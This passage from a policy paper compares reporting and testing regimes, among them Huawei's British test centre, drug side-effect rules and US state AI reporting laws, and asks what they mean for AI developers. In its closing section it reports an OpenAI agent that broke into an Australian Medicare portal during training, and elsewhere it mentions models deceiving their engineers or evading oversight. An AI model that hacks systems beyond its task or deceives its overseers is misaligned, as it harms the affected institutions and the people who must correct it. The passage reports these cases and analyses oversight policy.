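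The second big law, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, would require many operators of infrastructure such as power grids and hospitals to report cyber incidents. They would have 72 hours to report after they reasonably believe a serious incident has occurred, and 24 hours after they pay a ransom (Mascellino 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*). Congress paired the duty with strong protections. A government may not take enforcement action using information it obtained *solely* from a report, unless it accepts such reports in place of those it requires, and the report generally cannot be used as evidence in court. Officials who learn of the same incident from a customer or a news story can still act on it.

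Nobody knows yet whether this combination works, because the duty has not taken effect. CISA proposed a rule in April 2024 and missed its October 2025 deadline for finishing it. The final rule reached the White House for review on October 1, 2026, and was still there on November 10. Many commenters on the proposal wanted it to cover fewer companies and fit better with other reporting rules. For now, only civilian federal agencies have to report to CISA.

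### What carries over to AI developers

An AI rule could easily copy the "by itself" provision by barring officials from treating a reported jailbreak or near miss, on its own, as proof that the developer was careless. Developers will find flaws in any safeguard they test hard enough, so a company that reports many flaws may just be testing harder than its rivals. Such a rule would not have prevented the June 2026 export-control order, however, because officials acted on what they thought the model could do, and they could do that without blaming Anthropic.

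Direct reporting by subcontractors also has a close equivalent in AI. Developers sell through cloud companies that may be their investors, customers and competitors at once. A developer, or a business building on its model, should therefore be able to report a failure to the government without first giving the details to a commercial partner.

The Pentagon's clause binds a company only through its contracts, so a supplier that loses them will eventually have no duty under it. This weakness matters more for AI than for aircraft parts. Once the Pentagon had phased out Claude, such a clause would have given it little control over what Anthropic reported about later models. The False Claims Act has the same gap, since a company that isn't billing the government can't submit a false bill. A reporting duty meant to survive a blacklisting has to apply to whoever builds the model, much as the 2022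 law applies to whoever runs critical infrastructure.

Whistleblower suits against contractors also depend on a detailed standard. A former employee can show that the company claimed to meet a list of security requirements and did not. AI developers have no agreed list of requirements for a safe model. Congress could reward insiders who reveal that a developer lied to its testers, but courts would have trouble deciding what counted as a lie if the developer had promised only "appropriate" safeguards.

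A contractor reporting a break-in is usually the victim of a crime, whereas a developer reporting that its model deceived its engineers is reporting on its own product, which is much more embarrassing. Reports to the parts exchange are more similar because they concern faulty products, but a company there often reports a part that somebody else made. The closest counterpart to such a company in 2026 was Amazon, which found a flaw in Anthropic's model and told both Anthropic and the government. Like a contractor that reports a fake chip, Amazon should be safe from a lawsuit over an honest report, even if later tests show that the flaw was minor. Except in emergencies, it would also be sensible to give the developer a chance to respond before officials act, as the exchange does for suppliers.

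The 2015 act would need new definitions. Daniel thought the existing ones could arguably cover much of what AI companies need to share, but he wanted Congress to add problems such as distillation attacks, in which someone copies a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. The act probably already covers a software flaw passed to the government's vulnerability clearinghouse, but it may not cover a report that a model has tried to avoid oversight, because that can happen without an outside attacker.

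Perhaps the biggest difference is what a company stands to lose. ILC's $13 million settlement, one of the larger ones over cybersecurity, came two years after the conduct ended, following an investigation and negotiations with the Justice Department. The June order took Anthropic's main product off the market in an evening. A contractor that keeps reporting despite the risk of a fine might well stop if a report would probably halt its sales immediately. The contractors' record is therefore useful evidence about the effects of fines and lawsuits, but very weak evidence about how developers will behave when a report could lead to a shutdown.

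## Can testing continue once a state distrusts a company? Evidence from telecommunications

Testing can continue when a government distrusts a company, as it did between Britain and the Chinese equipment maker Huawei. British officials tested Huawei's equipment for a decade while treating the company as a security risk, and testing went on after ministers decided to remove that equipment from the country's 5G networks. Testing requires much more cooperation than filing an incident report. Over several months, the company has to hand over the product, answer questions and repair what the testers find, and distrust could lead either side to stop.

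### A test center that Huawei paid for

The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010, under an agreement between the company and the British government. Its staff looked for security flaws in the equipment Huawei sold to British phone and broadband companies, and they could read the source code. Huawei paid for the center and employed the staff, who all needed the clearance that Britain requires of its intelligence officers. GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, directed the technical work until its National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) took over.

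In June 2013, a parliamentary committee objected that the center's staff might not be independent of Huawei while on its payroll, and recommended that GCHQ employ them instead. The national security adviser, Kim Darroch, reviewed this and disagreed. In the UK government's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013), he argued that staff employed outside Huawei would lose access, because Huawei had nondisclosure agreements with hundreds of its suppliers. He also worried that taxpayers might be liable if GCHQ stood between Huawei and its customers. The staff therefore stayed with Huawei, but GCHQ would chair the panel that chose the center's senior managers, and a new board would oversee the center.

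The Oversight Board first met in 2014. The head of the NCSC later chaired it, a senior Huawei executive was deputy chair, and the other members came from government departments and phone companies. Ernst & Young audited the center's independence every year. The NCSC had the final say over which products the center tested. When the center found a flaw, it told the NCSC, the affected phone companies and Huawei's headquarters at the same time, so Huawei could not decide who heard about it. In rare cases the center could withhold the details from Huawei until British phone companies had protected their networks, and it did so in 2019.

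### What the testers found

In 2017, the HCSEC Oversight Board was still satisfied that the center's work had sufficiently mitigated the risks from Huawei. In its *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2018*, it could give "only limited assurance".

The main reason was that the testers could not be sure they were examining the right software. Phone networks run binaries, which are machine-readable programs produced from source code. To check that a binary comes from the code they have read, testers build the program themselves and compare the two. Huawei's build process was so disorderly that this rarely worked. Its headquarters had also been sending the center only part of the source code. Huawei sent everything again by the end of 2017, ahead of schedule, and every new package contained more code than the one it replaced.

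The center also found many ordinary flaws, and in 2018 it reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to phone companies, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019* (2019). Huawei said it would spend $2 billion over five years on better engineering, which the NCSC described as a proposed budget for activities Huawei had not yet specified. In 2019, testers found critical flaws in broadband equipment, and Huawei's repair introduced another major problem. The NCSC then made Huawei rewrite the code, according to the board's *Annual Report 2020* (2020). The board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021) covers the center's first year of work under a ban.

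| Year of testing | Product evaluations | The board's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 27 | Limited assurance, after years of satisfactory reports |
| 2018 | 39 | Limited assurance, with no material progress on the earlier problems |
| 2019 | 42 | Limited assurance and limited progress, though testers could now match code to binaries for eight product builds |
| 2020 | 24 | No overall improvement in quality, though Huawei fixed every vulnerability the center reported |

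The NCSC blamed these defects on poor engineering, which any capable attacker could exploit, and did not believe that the Chinese state had caused them. The board took the findings as a sign that the arrangement was working. This was a reasonable view, because a center that Huawei controlled would probably not have produced four years of such reports, with Huawei's own executive agreeing to each one. The center was much less successful at changing the company. Huawei usually repaired the particular flaws it was told about, but the NCSC never became confident that Huawei's engineering had improved.

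### Why Britain removed Huawei from 5G

Despite two years of bad reports that gave only limited assurance, the British government decided on January 28, 2020, that Huawei could keep supplying part of the country's networks, provided that the testing continued.

The United States put Huawei on its Entity List, a trade blacklist, in May 2019. On May 15, 2020, it also restricted the supply of Huawei-designed chips made with American technology. The NCSC concluded that the American export restrictions damaged the testing in two ways. The center belonged to Huawei's British subsidiary, which was itself on the Entity List, so Huawei might be unable to send the center products or designs. Huawei would also have to redesign its equipment around unfamiliar chips, or have new ones made with tools that nobody had tested. The NCSC thought it would be extremely hard, and perhaps impossible, to gain confidence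 in such equipment.

On July 14, ministers told phone companies to stop buying Huawei's 5G equipment after the end of the year and to remove what they had by the end of 2027. The NCSC's published analysis supports the purchasing ban better than the removal order. The NCSC recommended against using the redesigned 5G equipment, but it planned to keep overseeing the 5G equipment already in place and warned that removing Huawei from all networks quickly would be "perilous". Allowing seven years for removal addressed much of that concern. Ministers also had political reasons to go further, because the Trump administration had been pressing Britain to exclude Huawei and many Conservative members of Parliament wanted the same. The Oversight Board had no input into the decision.

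The test results became part of the legal case for the ban. The UK government's *Designated Vendor Direction under section 105Z1 of the Communications Act 2003*, which made the ban binding in October 2022, gives six reasons for it. One is the quality of Huawei's products, for which it cites the board's reports from 2018 to 2021. The others include the Chinese state's power over the company, the effect of the sanctions and the danger of depending on one supplier. The findings probably made the ban easier to justify, but they had not led to one on their own.

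Huawei had therefore paid for evidence that a government used to exclude it. A use restriction of the kind proposed for AI would not have prevented this, because the government acted on the same danger that the testers had been studying. Huawei had a better complaint about fairness. The UK government's *Proposals to issue a designation notice and designated vendor direction for Huawei* (2022) summarizes the company's argument that its products faced more scrutiny than anyone else's and that officials could not show they were worse. The government replied that the risks from Huawei, taken together, were much greater than those from other suppliers, but it did not point to equivalent tests of Ericsson or Nokia. A company that lets testers in will build up a longer public record of flaws than a rival that keeps them out. An AI developer would have the same grievance if officials restricted its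 model based on tests that its competitors had never taken.

### What became of the testing

The center got around the American sanctions by moving to a new company, Cyber Security Evaluations Limited, on November 1, 2020. The new company still belonged indirectly to Huawei but was not on the Entity List. The center ended the year with 39 staff, the same as a year before. It completed fewer evaluations than in 2019, mainly because the pandemic kept people out of its secure building.

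Huawei kept cooperating in the months after the ban. One of the longest-running problems was that a very large number of circuit boards in British networks ran an outdated operating system. By the end of 2020, Huawei and the phone companies had updated or replaced about half the boards, and another quarter had reached the end of their supported life.

The arrangement showed some signs of strain. The letter that allowed the center's director to spend money and hire people expired on December 20, and Huawei was late in renewing it. Six of the nine pieces of hardware the center requested that year arrived late. More seriously, a contractual matter connected with the new telecommunications security bill limited the NCSC's choice of products to test. The HCSEC Oversight Board did not describe the matter or accuse Huawei of retaliating, and it found that the center remained independent. But all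 three episodes involved things Huawei controlled as the center's owner and funder, and a company that wanted to weaken the testing could have used any of them without refusing to cooperate.

The 2022 direction then made the testing a legal requirement. From April 14, 2023, a phone company that received the direction could keep using its remaining Huawei equipment only if the equipment had been evaluated and the company reasonably considered it as secure as comparable equipment from other makers. The government expected the center to do most of the evaluations. An earlier draft would have required companies to send all equipment and software there before using it, but phone companies feared that this would delay emergency repairs. The final version lets them install urgent patches before evaluation, and lets ministers approve another method if the center can no longer do the evaluations.

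One respondent complained that the draft also made phone companies give the NCSC too much information, with too few safeguards on how it could be used. In its reply, the UK government agreed that the requirement was disproportionate and narrowed the circumstances in which it applied, but mentioned no new limits on how the information could be used.

Meanwhile, the public stopped seeing the results. City AM's *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years* relays a claim in the Telegraph that Nadine Dorries, then the minister responsible, decided to shelve the next annual report. The center was still working in Banbury when the article appeared, but outsiders can't judge how thorough its work was without the reports.

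The testing informed the ban but did not cause it, and it continued afterward with a narrower purpose. Before 2020, it had helped Huawei keep selling. Afterward, in mobile networks, it mostly made old equipment safer until engineers could remove it. It kept more of its purpose in fixed broadband, where the NCSC had found only one established alternative supplier and feared that excluding Huawei would make the networks less secure. Britain kept testing despite the ban because the equipment was still carrying people's calls and someone had to check it.

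### China's suspension of Alibaba Cloud

A government can also close a channel to punish the company using it. A security engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba Cloud discovered Log4Shell, the flaw in the Log4j software that Anthropic later used to illustrate its jailbreak scale. On November 24, 2021, Alibaba Cloud reported the flaw privately to the Apache Software Foundation, the nonprofit that maintains Log4j. This is normal practice, because the maintainer has to write the fix. The flaw became public about two weeks later, and attackers around the world began exploiting it.

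On December 22, Chinese media reported that the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology had suspended Alibaba Cloud for six months from a partnership for sharing information on cyber threats. The ministry complained that the company had not told it about the flaw promptly. Alibaba Cloud responded that it had not realized at first how serious the flaw was, and promised to improve.

A Chinese regulation that took effect that September gives makers of network products two days to report flaws in them to the ministry. Log4j was not Alibaba's product, so it is debatable whether the company broke the rule. The suspension was also rather self-defeating, since it shut out a company that had just found one of the worst software flaws in years. The ministry may have lost little information, though, because the legal duty to report continued. The suspension probably mattered more for its effect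 on other Chinese companies, which learned that reporting a flaw only to the maintainer could get them into public trouble.

The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, raised a different concern in its July 2022 report on Log4j, noting that China's rule could give Beijing early knowledge of flaws, which it might exploit before anyone had fixed them. People would have the same suspicion of any government that demanded to hear about a model's weaknesses first, particularly if its testers worked for an intelligence agency.

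Amazon was in a similar position with the flaw in Fable 5, but told officials as well as the developer. A sensible rule would let the finder tell the developer first, with a short deadline for telling the government if the flaw is dangerous. A fine for missing the deadline would punish the finder without cutting off its future reports.

### The review board and Salt Typhoon

The board that examined Log4j later lost its members. President Biden had created it by executive order in 2021 to investigate major cyber incidents, much as the National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes. Its members were government officials and private experts. It could not compel testimony, but it was willing to embarrass a powerful company. After an inquiry in which Microsoft cooperated, the board concluded in 2024 that the company, one of the government's largest software suppliers, could have prevented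 a break-in that gave Chinese hackers access to American officials' email.

The board's next subject was Salt Typhoon, a hacking group that US officials link to the Chinese government. In November 2024 the FBI and CISA confirmed that hackers working for China had broken into several telecommunications companies. The hackers had stolen records of customers' calls, intercepted the communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics, and copied information about court-ordered wiretaps. By the end of December the White House had counted nine affected companies.

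On January 20, 2025, the day President Trump returned to office, the acting secretary of homeland security ended all memberships on the department's advisory committees, including the review board, citing misuse of resources. The board had only just begun its inquiry and had published nothing about the intrusions. Because the order covered every committee, it is poor evidence that anyone wanted to stop this inquiry in particular. But it still ended the board's work, and no statute prevented that.

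The phone companies had disclosed little by then, and they disclosed it unevenly:

- **T-Mobile** gave the fullest early account. In November 2024 its security chief wrote that intruders had tried to get in through another provider's network, that T-Mobile had cut the connection, and that they had not reached customers' calls, voicemails or texts.
- **AT&T** said in late December that it could detect no state-backed hackers in its networks at that time, and that the hackers had targeted a small number of people of intelligence interest.
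- **Verizon** said at about the same time that it had contained the incident, and also described the targets as a small number of prominent customers in government and politics.

AT&T and Verizon did not say in their statements how the hackers had got in or how many customers' call records they had taken. Senator Maria Cantwell later asked for the network assessments done by Mandiant, a Google-owned security firm, so that she could check the companies' assurances. In February 2026 she complained that AT&T and Verizon had blocked Mandiant from handing over the assessments.

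Some of this silence is reasonable, because a detailed account could help other attackers and the FBI was still investigating. Legal risk seems to have mattered too. The news site Nextgov/FCW reported in 2025 that outside lawyers had told security staff at two large telecommunications companies not to look for signs of Salt Typhoon. The report relied on one unnamed person, so it is weak evidence, but the motive is easy to understand, because a company that never finds an intrusion has nothing to report. In the disclosure model, penalties for concealment do not apply to such a company, because it has deliberately avoided finding out whether there was an intrusion.

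The board was the body best placed to question all the phone companies and publish a single account, but they might have told it little. Microsoft's cooperation is an imperfect precedent, because a government customer had discovered the Microsoft break-in and the basic facts were already known. The loss of the board also can't explain what the phone companies withheld before January 2025. That month, the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates them, ruled that they had a legal duty to secure their networks. Under new leadership, it withdrew the ruling in November 2025, preferring voluntary commitments. That left Congress asking for documents that the companies could decline to provide.

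The Banbury center proved more durable than the review board, even though it looked less independent because Huawei funded and staffed it. Phone companies could not use Huawei's equipment without the center, so several parties had a reason to keep it running. The review board had no users who depended on it, and a single memo removed all its members.

### What carries over to AI developers

Britain distrusted Huawei largely because it feared that Beijing could order the company or its employees to do harm, and no repair or contract term could remove that fear. The Pentagon's distrust of Anthropic grew out of a negotiation, and new officials or a new agreement could end it. That difference should make continued testing easier to defend when the developer is domestic, and CAISI's partnership with Anthropic did outlast the blacklisting. A domestic company can also challenge the government in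 court on constitutional grounds. However, Huawei had to accept testing in order to sell in Britain, whereas an American developer that felt mistreated could stop taking part.

Distrust of a foreign AI developer is in one respect easier to handle than distrust of Huawei, because some Chinese developers publish their models' weights and anyone can test those without permission. CAISI tested DeepSeek's models this way in 2025.

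Testers also can't inspect a model as directly as source code. The engineers in Banbury could point to a faulty line and ask Huawei to rewrite it. A model's weights are billions of numbers that nobody can read in that way, so testers have to run the model and watch what it does. Even if they find no dangerous behavior, the model may still have one. Testers can also lose access more easily, because the developer usually runs the model on its own computers and can cut them off.

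For a long time, the center could not confirm that the product it tested was the one in use, but AI testers have an advantage here. If a government holds a copy of a model's weights, it can compare a digital fingerprint of that file with that of the deployed file in minutes. This would answer part of the Pentagon's worry about secret alterations, though it would not reveal a harmful behavior that was already in the model when testers approved it. If the public reaches the model through the developer's servers, testers would have to rely on the company's records or repeat their tests after release.

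The number of customers a company has affects both its own and the government's reasons to continue testing. Huawei sold network equipment to a limited group of British phone companies, and the government could direct 35 providers at once. Once the ban had closed most of that market, Huawei had less and less to gain from paying for tests. After the Pentagon stopped using Claude, Anthropic still had a business to protect, and the public was still exposed to any risks from the model. The case for testing a blacklisted AI developer's models is therefore stronger than it was for Huawei's 5G equipment, which was being removed from British networks.

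## Do reporting duties hold during commercial disputes? Evidence from medicines

Huawei kept paying for tests partly because British phone companies could not use its equipment without them. Drug companies are in a similar position, since they have to report side effects for as long as they want to sell a drug. That duty applies even when a company is in a dispute with a government, as AstraZeneca was with the European Union in 2021.

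### AstraZeneca and the European Union

In August 2020 the European Commission, the EU's executive, agreed to buy 300 million doses of the Covid-19 vaccine that AstraZeneca was developing with Oxford University. On January 22, 2021, a week before the EU authorized the vaccine, the company warned that early deliveries would fall far short. By the end of March it had supplied about 30 million of the 120 million doses the Commission had expected. The contract required AstraZeneca to make its "best reasonable efforts". The company took this to mean it owed no fixed number of doses by a given date. The Commission argued that reasonable efforts included supplying the EU from British factories.

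Over the same months the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses medicines for the EU, was investigating whether the vaccine caused rare blood clots.

| 2021 | Supply dispute | Safety oversight |
|---|---|---|
| January | The Commission introduced export controls on vaccines on January 29 | The EMA recommended authorizing the vaccine the same day, and the Commission did so |
| March | Italy blocked a shipment of about 250,000 doses to Australia, and the Commission started the contract's dispute procedure | Several countries paused vaccinations; on March 18 the EMA's safety committee found that the benefits still outweighed the risks |
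| April | The Commission sued AstraZeneca in Brussels on April 23 | On April 7 the committee listed unusual clots with low platelets as a very rare side effect; on April 23 the EMA published an analysis of benefits and risks by age |
| June | On June 18 the court ordered AstraZeneca to deliver 50 million doses by late September or pay €10 for each missing dose | The committee advised against the vaccine for people with a history of a rare condition that makes blood vessels leak |
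| September | The two sides settled on September 3, with AstraZeneca agreeing to deliver the remaining 200 million doses by March 2022 | The committee added a rare nerve disorder to the list of possible side effects |

By March 22 the EU's side-effects database held 62 reports of clots in the veins that drain the brain and 24 of clots in the abdomen, and 18 of these patients had died. About 25 million people in Britain and the European Economic Area had received the vaccine by then, so there was roughly one report for every 290,000 people vaccinated. Regulators can only spot a pattern this rare if reports keep arriving from many countries, and an interruption of a few weeks might well have delayed the warning.

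The dispute does not seem to have caused any such interruption. In late March the EMA even eased the shortage by approving a Dutch factory to make the vaccine's active ingredient.

### Why the safety review continued

The law is part of the explanation. Under EU rules, a company has 15 days to report a serious suspected side effect of an authorized medicine, and the Commission can fine it up to 5% of its EU turnover for neglecting its safety duties. These duties come with the authorization, not the purchase contract, so AstraZeneca would have had to keep reporting even if the Commission had canceled every order.

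But the review would probably have gone ahead even if AstraZeneca had stopped reporting. Doctors and patients can report side effects directly to national regulators, which must themselves send serious cases to the EU database within 15 days. Authorities in Austria, Denmark, Norway and Germany raised some of the earliest concerns. AI has no equivalent of these doctors and patients for failures inside a developer's own systems.

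Both sides also wanted the review to succeed. AstraZeneca could not sell a vaccine that the EMA no longer trusted, and the Commission, which was suing the company for more doses, needed Europeans to accept the vaccine.

The EMA's scientific committees assessed the clots while the Commission's lawyers handled the contract. The two bodies were not fully separate, because the EMA is an EU agency and the Commission formally grants the authorizations and appoints some members of the safety committee. The EMA kept finding in the vaccine's favor while the Commission was in court against its maker, which is some evidence of independence. The evidence would be stronger if the Commission had wanted the opposite finding.

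The governments of Germany, France, Italy and Spain all paused the vaccine on March 15, before the EMA had finished its review. Nicola Magrini, who ran Italy's medicines agency, told the newspaper la Repubblica that the pause was a political choice. He meant that Italy had followed its neighbors, not that it was punishing the company for late deliveries.

There is no public evidence that AstraZeneca held back safety reports during the dispute. The case is therefore good evidence that legally required safety reporting can continue while a government and a company fight over a contract. It is much weaker evidence that a company with something to hide would keep reporting.

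### Indonesia's flu samples

The World Health Organization (WHO) has coordinated a network of flu laboratories since 1952. Countries sent virus samples to the network mostly by custom, and the laboratories used them to track mutations and prepare vaccines. In early 2007 Indonesia stopped sending samples of H5N1 bird flu, which had killed more people there than in any other country.

Indonesia stopped sharing virus samples after learning that an Australian company had used an Indonesian strain to develop a vaccine. The health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, objected that poor countries were giving away viruses and could not then afford the vaccines made from them. She had a point, because rich countries had already reserved much of the world's capacity to make pandemic vaccines. But scientists also needed the samples to find out whether the virus was starting to spread more easily between people.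 Indonesia was using safety cooperation as leverage in a dispute about access to medicines, and for years it shared only a few samples.

Indonesia went on notifying the WHO of human cases while it withheld most of the viruses, which suggests that its legal duty to report held better than the custom of sharing samples. The International Health Regulations, which took effect in June 2007, require a country to tell the WHO about any human case of a new type of flu within 24 hours of assessing it, but they do not expressly require it to send samples. The duty to report did not hold perfectly, because in June 2008 Supari's ministry stopped announcing each death promptly. The regulations include no fines, so Indonesia risked little beyond criticism.

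In May 2011 WHO members adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, which answered much of Indonesia's complaint:

- Countries should share samples of flu viruses that could cause a pandemic rapidly and systematically.
- A vaccine maker that receives these materials signs a contract promising benefits in return. It can, for example, donate at least 10% of its pandemic vaccine to the WHO as it produces it, or reserve that share for the WHO at affordable prices.
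- Companies that use the network together pay half its running costs, which came to about $28 million a year when the framework began.

The framework does not legally bind countries, but manufacturers sign binding contracts. Its designers attached most of the legal obligations to providing benefits, because a lack of benefits had led Indonesia to stop sharing.

An AI developer that withheld a model from testers to win a contract dispute would be acting much as Indonesia did. A government could make this less tempting by promising something valuable in return for access, such as full test results and warnings about hackers targeting the company. The promise would need to be as binding as the manufacturers' contracts, since the government could otherwise withdraw the benefits during a dispute.

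### The American rules on side effects

When a drug company in the United States first hears of a side effect that is both serious and unexpected, it must send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) an "alert report" within 15 calendar days. Serious effects include death, a threat to life, a stay in hospital and lasting disability. An effect is unexpected if the drug's current label doesn't list it. The company must then investigate and report anything important it learns within another 15 days. It reports other side effects quarterly for the first three years after approval and normally once a year after that.

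The company has to report even if it doubts that its drug was to blame. Under the same regulation, a report is therefore not necessarily an admission that the drug caused or contributed to the harm, and the company may deny that it did. This lets the company report while the facts are still unclear. The Pentagon has a similar rule that a reported break-in is not, by itself, evidence of poor security.

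Despite the disclaimer, patients can sue, and the FDA can change a drug's label or take it off the market because of what it learns from the reports. The FDA also publishes much of their content in a database, without patients' names. Companies still send it hundreds of thousands of reports a year. They know that the FDA can withdraw a drug's approval if its maker fails to report, and that doctors and patients may report the same case themselves.

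In a 2015 paper in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, Paul Ma, Iván Marinovic and Pinar Karaca-Mandic examined about 1.6 million reports subject to the 15-day rule between 2004 and 2014 and found that about 10% arrived late. Reports were slightly more likely to be late if the patient had died, perhaps because companies were delaying bad news or because they needed longer to investigate deaths. An on-time rate of 90% is still good, but it excludes any reports that companies never sent.

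Some companies hide problems altogether. In 2003 Endovascular Technologies, a subsidiary of the device maker Guidant, pleaded guilty to ten felonies. It had concealed thousands of malfunctions in a device for repairing weakened arteries, despite having a similar duty to report them. Guidant agreed to pay $92.4 million. The FDA had learned of the concealment from an anonymous letter by employees, so the penalty depended on insiders willing to talk.

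### How well AI companies have kept voluntary promises

AI companies have made many non-binding promises to share safety information. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies signed eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. One was to share information with governments and other companies about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for public evidence up to the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple scored lowest with 13%. On sharing information, the results depended heavily on how much the promise required:

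| Promise | Companies with public evidence of keeping it |
|---|---|
| Join a forum for sharing information | 16 of 16 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 of 16 |
| Take part in a forum that shares information on risks | 7 of 16 |
| Share information with governments | 2 of 16 |

Every company passed the easiest question by belonging to a consortium run by the AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor. Only OpenAI and Anthropic passed the hardest question, because they had signed testing agreements with the institute.

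These figures could be too low, because most of the commitments did not require companies to publish anything, and a company may have shared information privately. They could also be too high, because a company can sign an agreement without sharing anything. If a signed agreement is enough, Google and Microsoft would now pass too, because they signed agreements with CAISI in May 2026. That would still leave 12 of the 16 companies with no known evidence, though several of them do not build frontier models and may have had little to share.

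Companies' own safety policies are often too vague for anyone to tell whether they have followed them. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 such policies against 65 criteria drawn partly from aviation and nuclear power. The scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Many companies wrote that they "may consider" a step as significant as pausing development, or would take it "as appropriate". A company that adopted the best practices from its rivals' policies would have scored 54%, so the low scores are not simply the result of an impossible standard. But the researchers worked at SaferAI, a nonprofit that promotes the kind of risk management they were measuring, and they graded companies' written policies rather than their conduct.

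Neither study measured whether promises hold during a dispute. They do show that if a company stopped cooperating, a government would have little basis for accusing it of breaking a promise, because a breach is hard to show when the developer promised only to share "as appropriate".

### Reporting laws for AI

In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) recommended a system for reporting harms from AI after its release, like the one for side effects of medicines. They argued that existing regulators could deal with many of the problems the system uncovered. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had requested the report, and three months after it appeared he signed SB 53, a law on frontier AI. New York's RAISE Act followed that December, and the state amended it in early 2026 to bring it closer to California's law. The table compares both laws with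 the reporting duty in the EU's AI Act.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (AI Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 1, 2026 | From January 1, 2027 | Reporting duty since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |
| Trigger | Death or injury caused by theft of or tampering with a model's weights, or by loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raises that risk | Much the same | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of fundamental-rights law |
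| Deadline | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; between 2 and 15 days for companies that signed the code of practice |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Confidentiality | Exempt from public-records requests, but officials may pass reports to other agencies and the federal government | Similar exemption | Officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information |
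| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation, for developers with over $500 million in revenue | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

All three duties apply to whoever builds the model, whether or not any government buys it. The Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic therefore did not change the company's duty to report to California. A developer in conflict with the federal government must keep reporting to officials outside that conflict unless Congress overrides the state laws, as some federal proposals would.

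This is an advantage over a voluntary agreement, but the state laws don't cover most of what safety testers would want to know. A drug company must report a death that its drug may have had nothing to do with. In California, a developer that loses control of a model must report the incident only if someone has died or been hurt or another trigger applies. Only the trigger for models that deceive their developers clearly covers near misses. A developer would not have to report a jailbreak like the one Amazon found in Fable 5 unless it led to serious harm.

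California's law also lacks the disclaimer in the drug rules. A developer that reports an injury comes close to conceding that its model caused the injury, so its lawyers have a reason to conclude that no reportable incident occurred. Adding a sentence like the FDA's would make developers somewhat less reluctant to report, with almost no downside.

A developer in a dispute with the federal government might worry more about where its report goes next. California officials may send it to the federal government. They must first seriously consider trade secrets and security, but the law does not restrict what federal officials may do with the report afterward. In the EU, confidentiality rules mainly protect business secrets and ongoing investigations, and would not clearly stop the Commission from considering a report in other dealings with the company.

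For a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue, the EU's maximum fine (P in the disclosure model) is $300 million, 300 times California's $1 million maximum for a single violation. California can also fine a large developer that breaks its own published safety framework up to $1 million. As Stelling and colleagues point out, it is unclear what would count as a violation, and vague frameworks make this harder to determine.

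### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website of Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance. OpenAI had no known conflict with the Australian government, so the incident is a test of how quickly a developer reports when relations are good and it has no clear legal deadline.

Documents that the government released to parliament, described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), show that OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. Early on June 19, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency, then broke into a Medicare statistics portal and retrieved both public and non-public data. This happened during the training of an internal model that lacked the safeguards on the company's public products, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes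 for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026).

OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by August 12, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On September 10 it emailed Services Australia, 83 days after the break-in. The email described how the model had made the server carry out its instructions, and said there was no evidence that the model had reached patient records or personal information. OpenAI also offered a briefing and supporting evidence.

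But it sent the message to an inbox where members of the public report security flaws. Staff did not see the message for almost 36 hours, and they confirmed the flaw on September 15. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the incident nine days after the email arrived. Government staff also worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before they were ready to. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on September 23 at the United Nations and called it "fundamentally unacceptable", as Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026) reports.

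If OpenAI discovered the breach on August 12, a 15-day legal deadline like California's would have required a report by August 27, two weeks earlier than the actual one. A 72-hour deadline would have required one by August 15, almost four weeks earlier. Neither would have shortened the 54 days before the breach first appears in OpenAI's records, because both deadlines run from the day a company discovers an incident.

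None of the three laws clearly covered the breach. Nobody was hurt, so California's main triggers did not apply, and New York's law was not yet in force. The EU's code of practice requires companies to report some serious cyberattacks within five days, but this model was not on the market and the victim was in Australia.

A named recipient might have saved almost as much time inside the government as a deadline would have saved at OpenAI. If the email had gone to a staffed incident desk with instructions to alert the AI Safety Institute, officials could have known within hours. OpenAI could also have made the email harder to overlook by calling someone once it knew that its model had broken into a government system.

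Services Australia's record suggests that a legal duty to report may not be enough to produce prompt reports. Australian privacy law requires organizations to notify the privacy regulator of serious data breaches as soon as practicable. iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* describes an audit which found that 117 of the agency's 165 notices between mid-2018 and mid-2025 (71%) took 50 days or more. The agency is a public body, and it had no dispute that would explain the delays. The comparison with OpenAI is imperfect, because tracing whose data a breach exposed can take a long time. But a deadline that nobody enforces may not produce faster reports than goodwill does.

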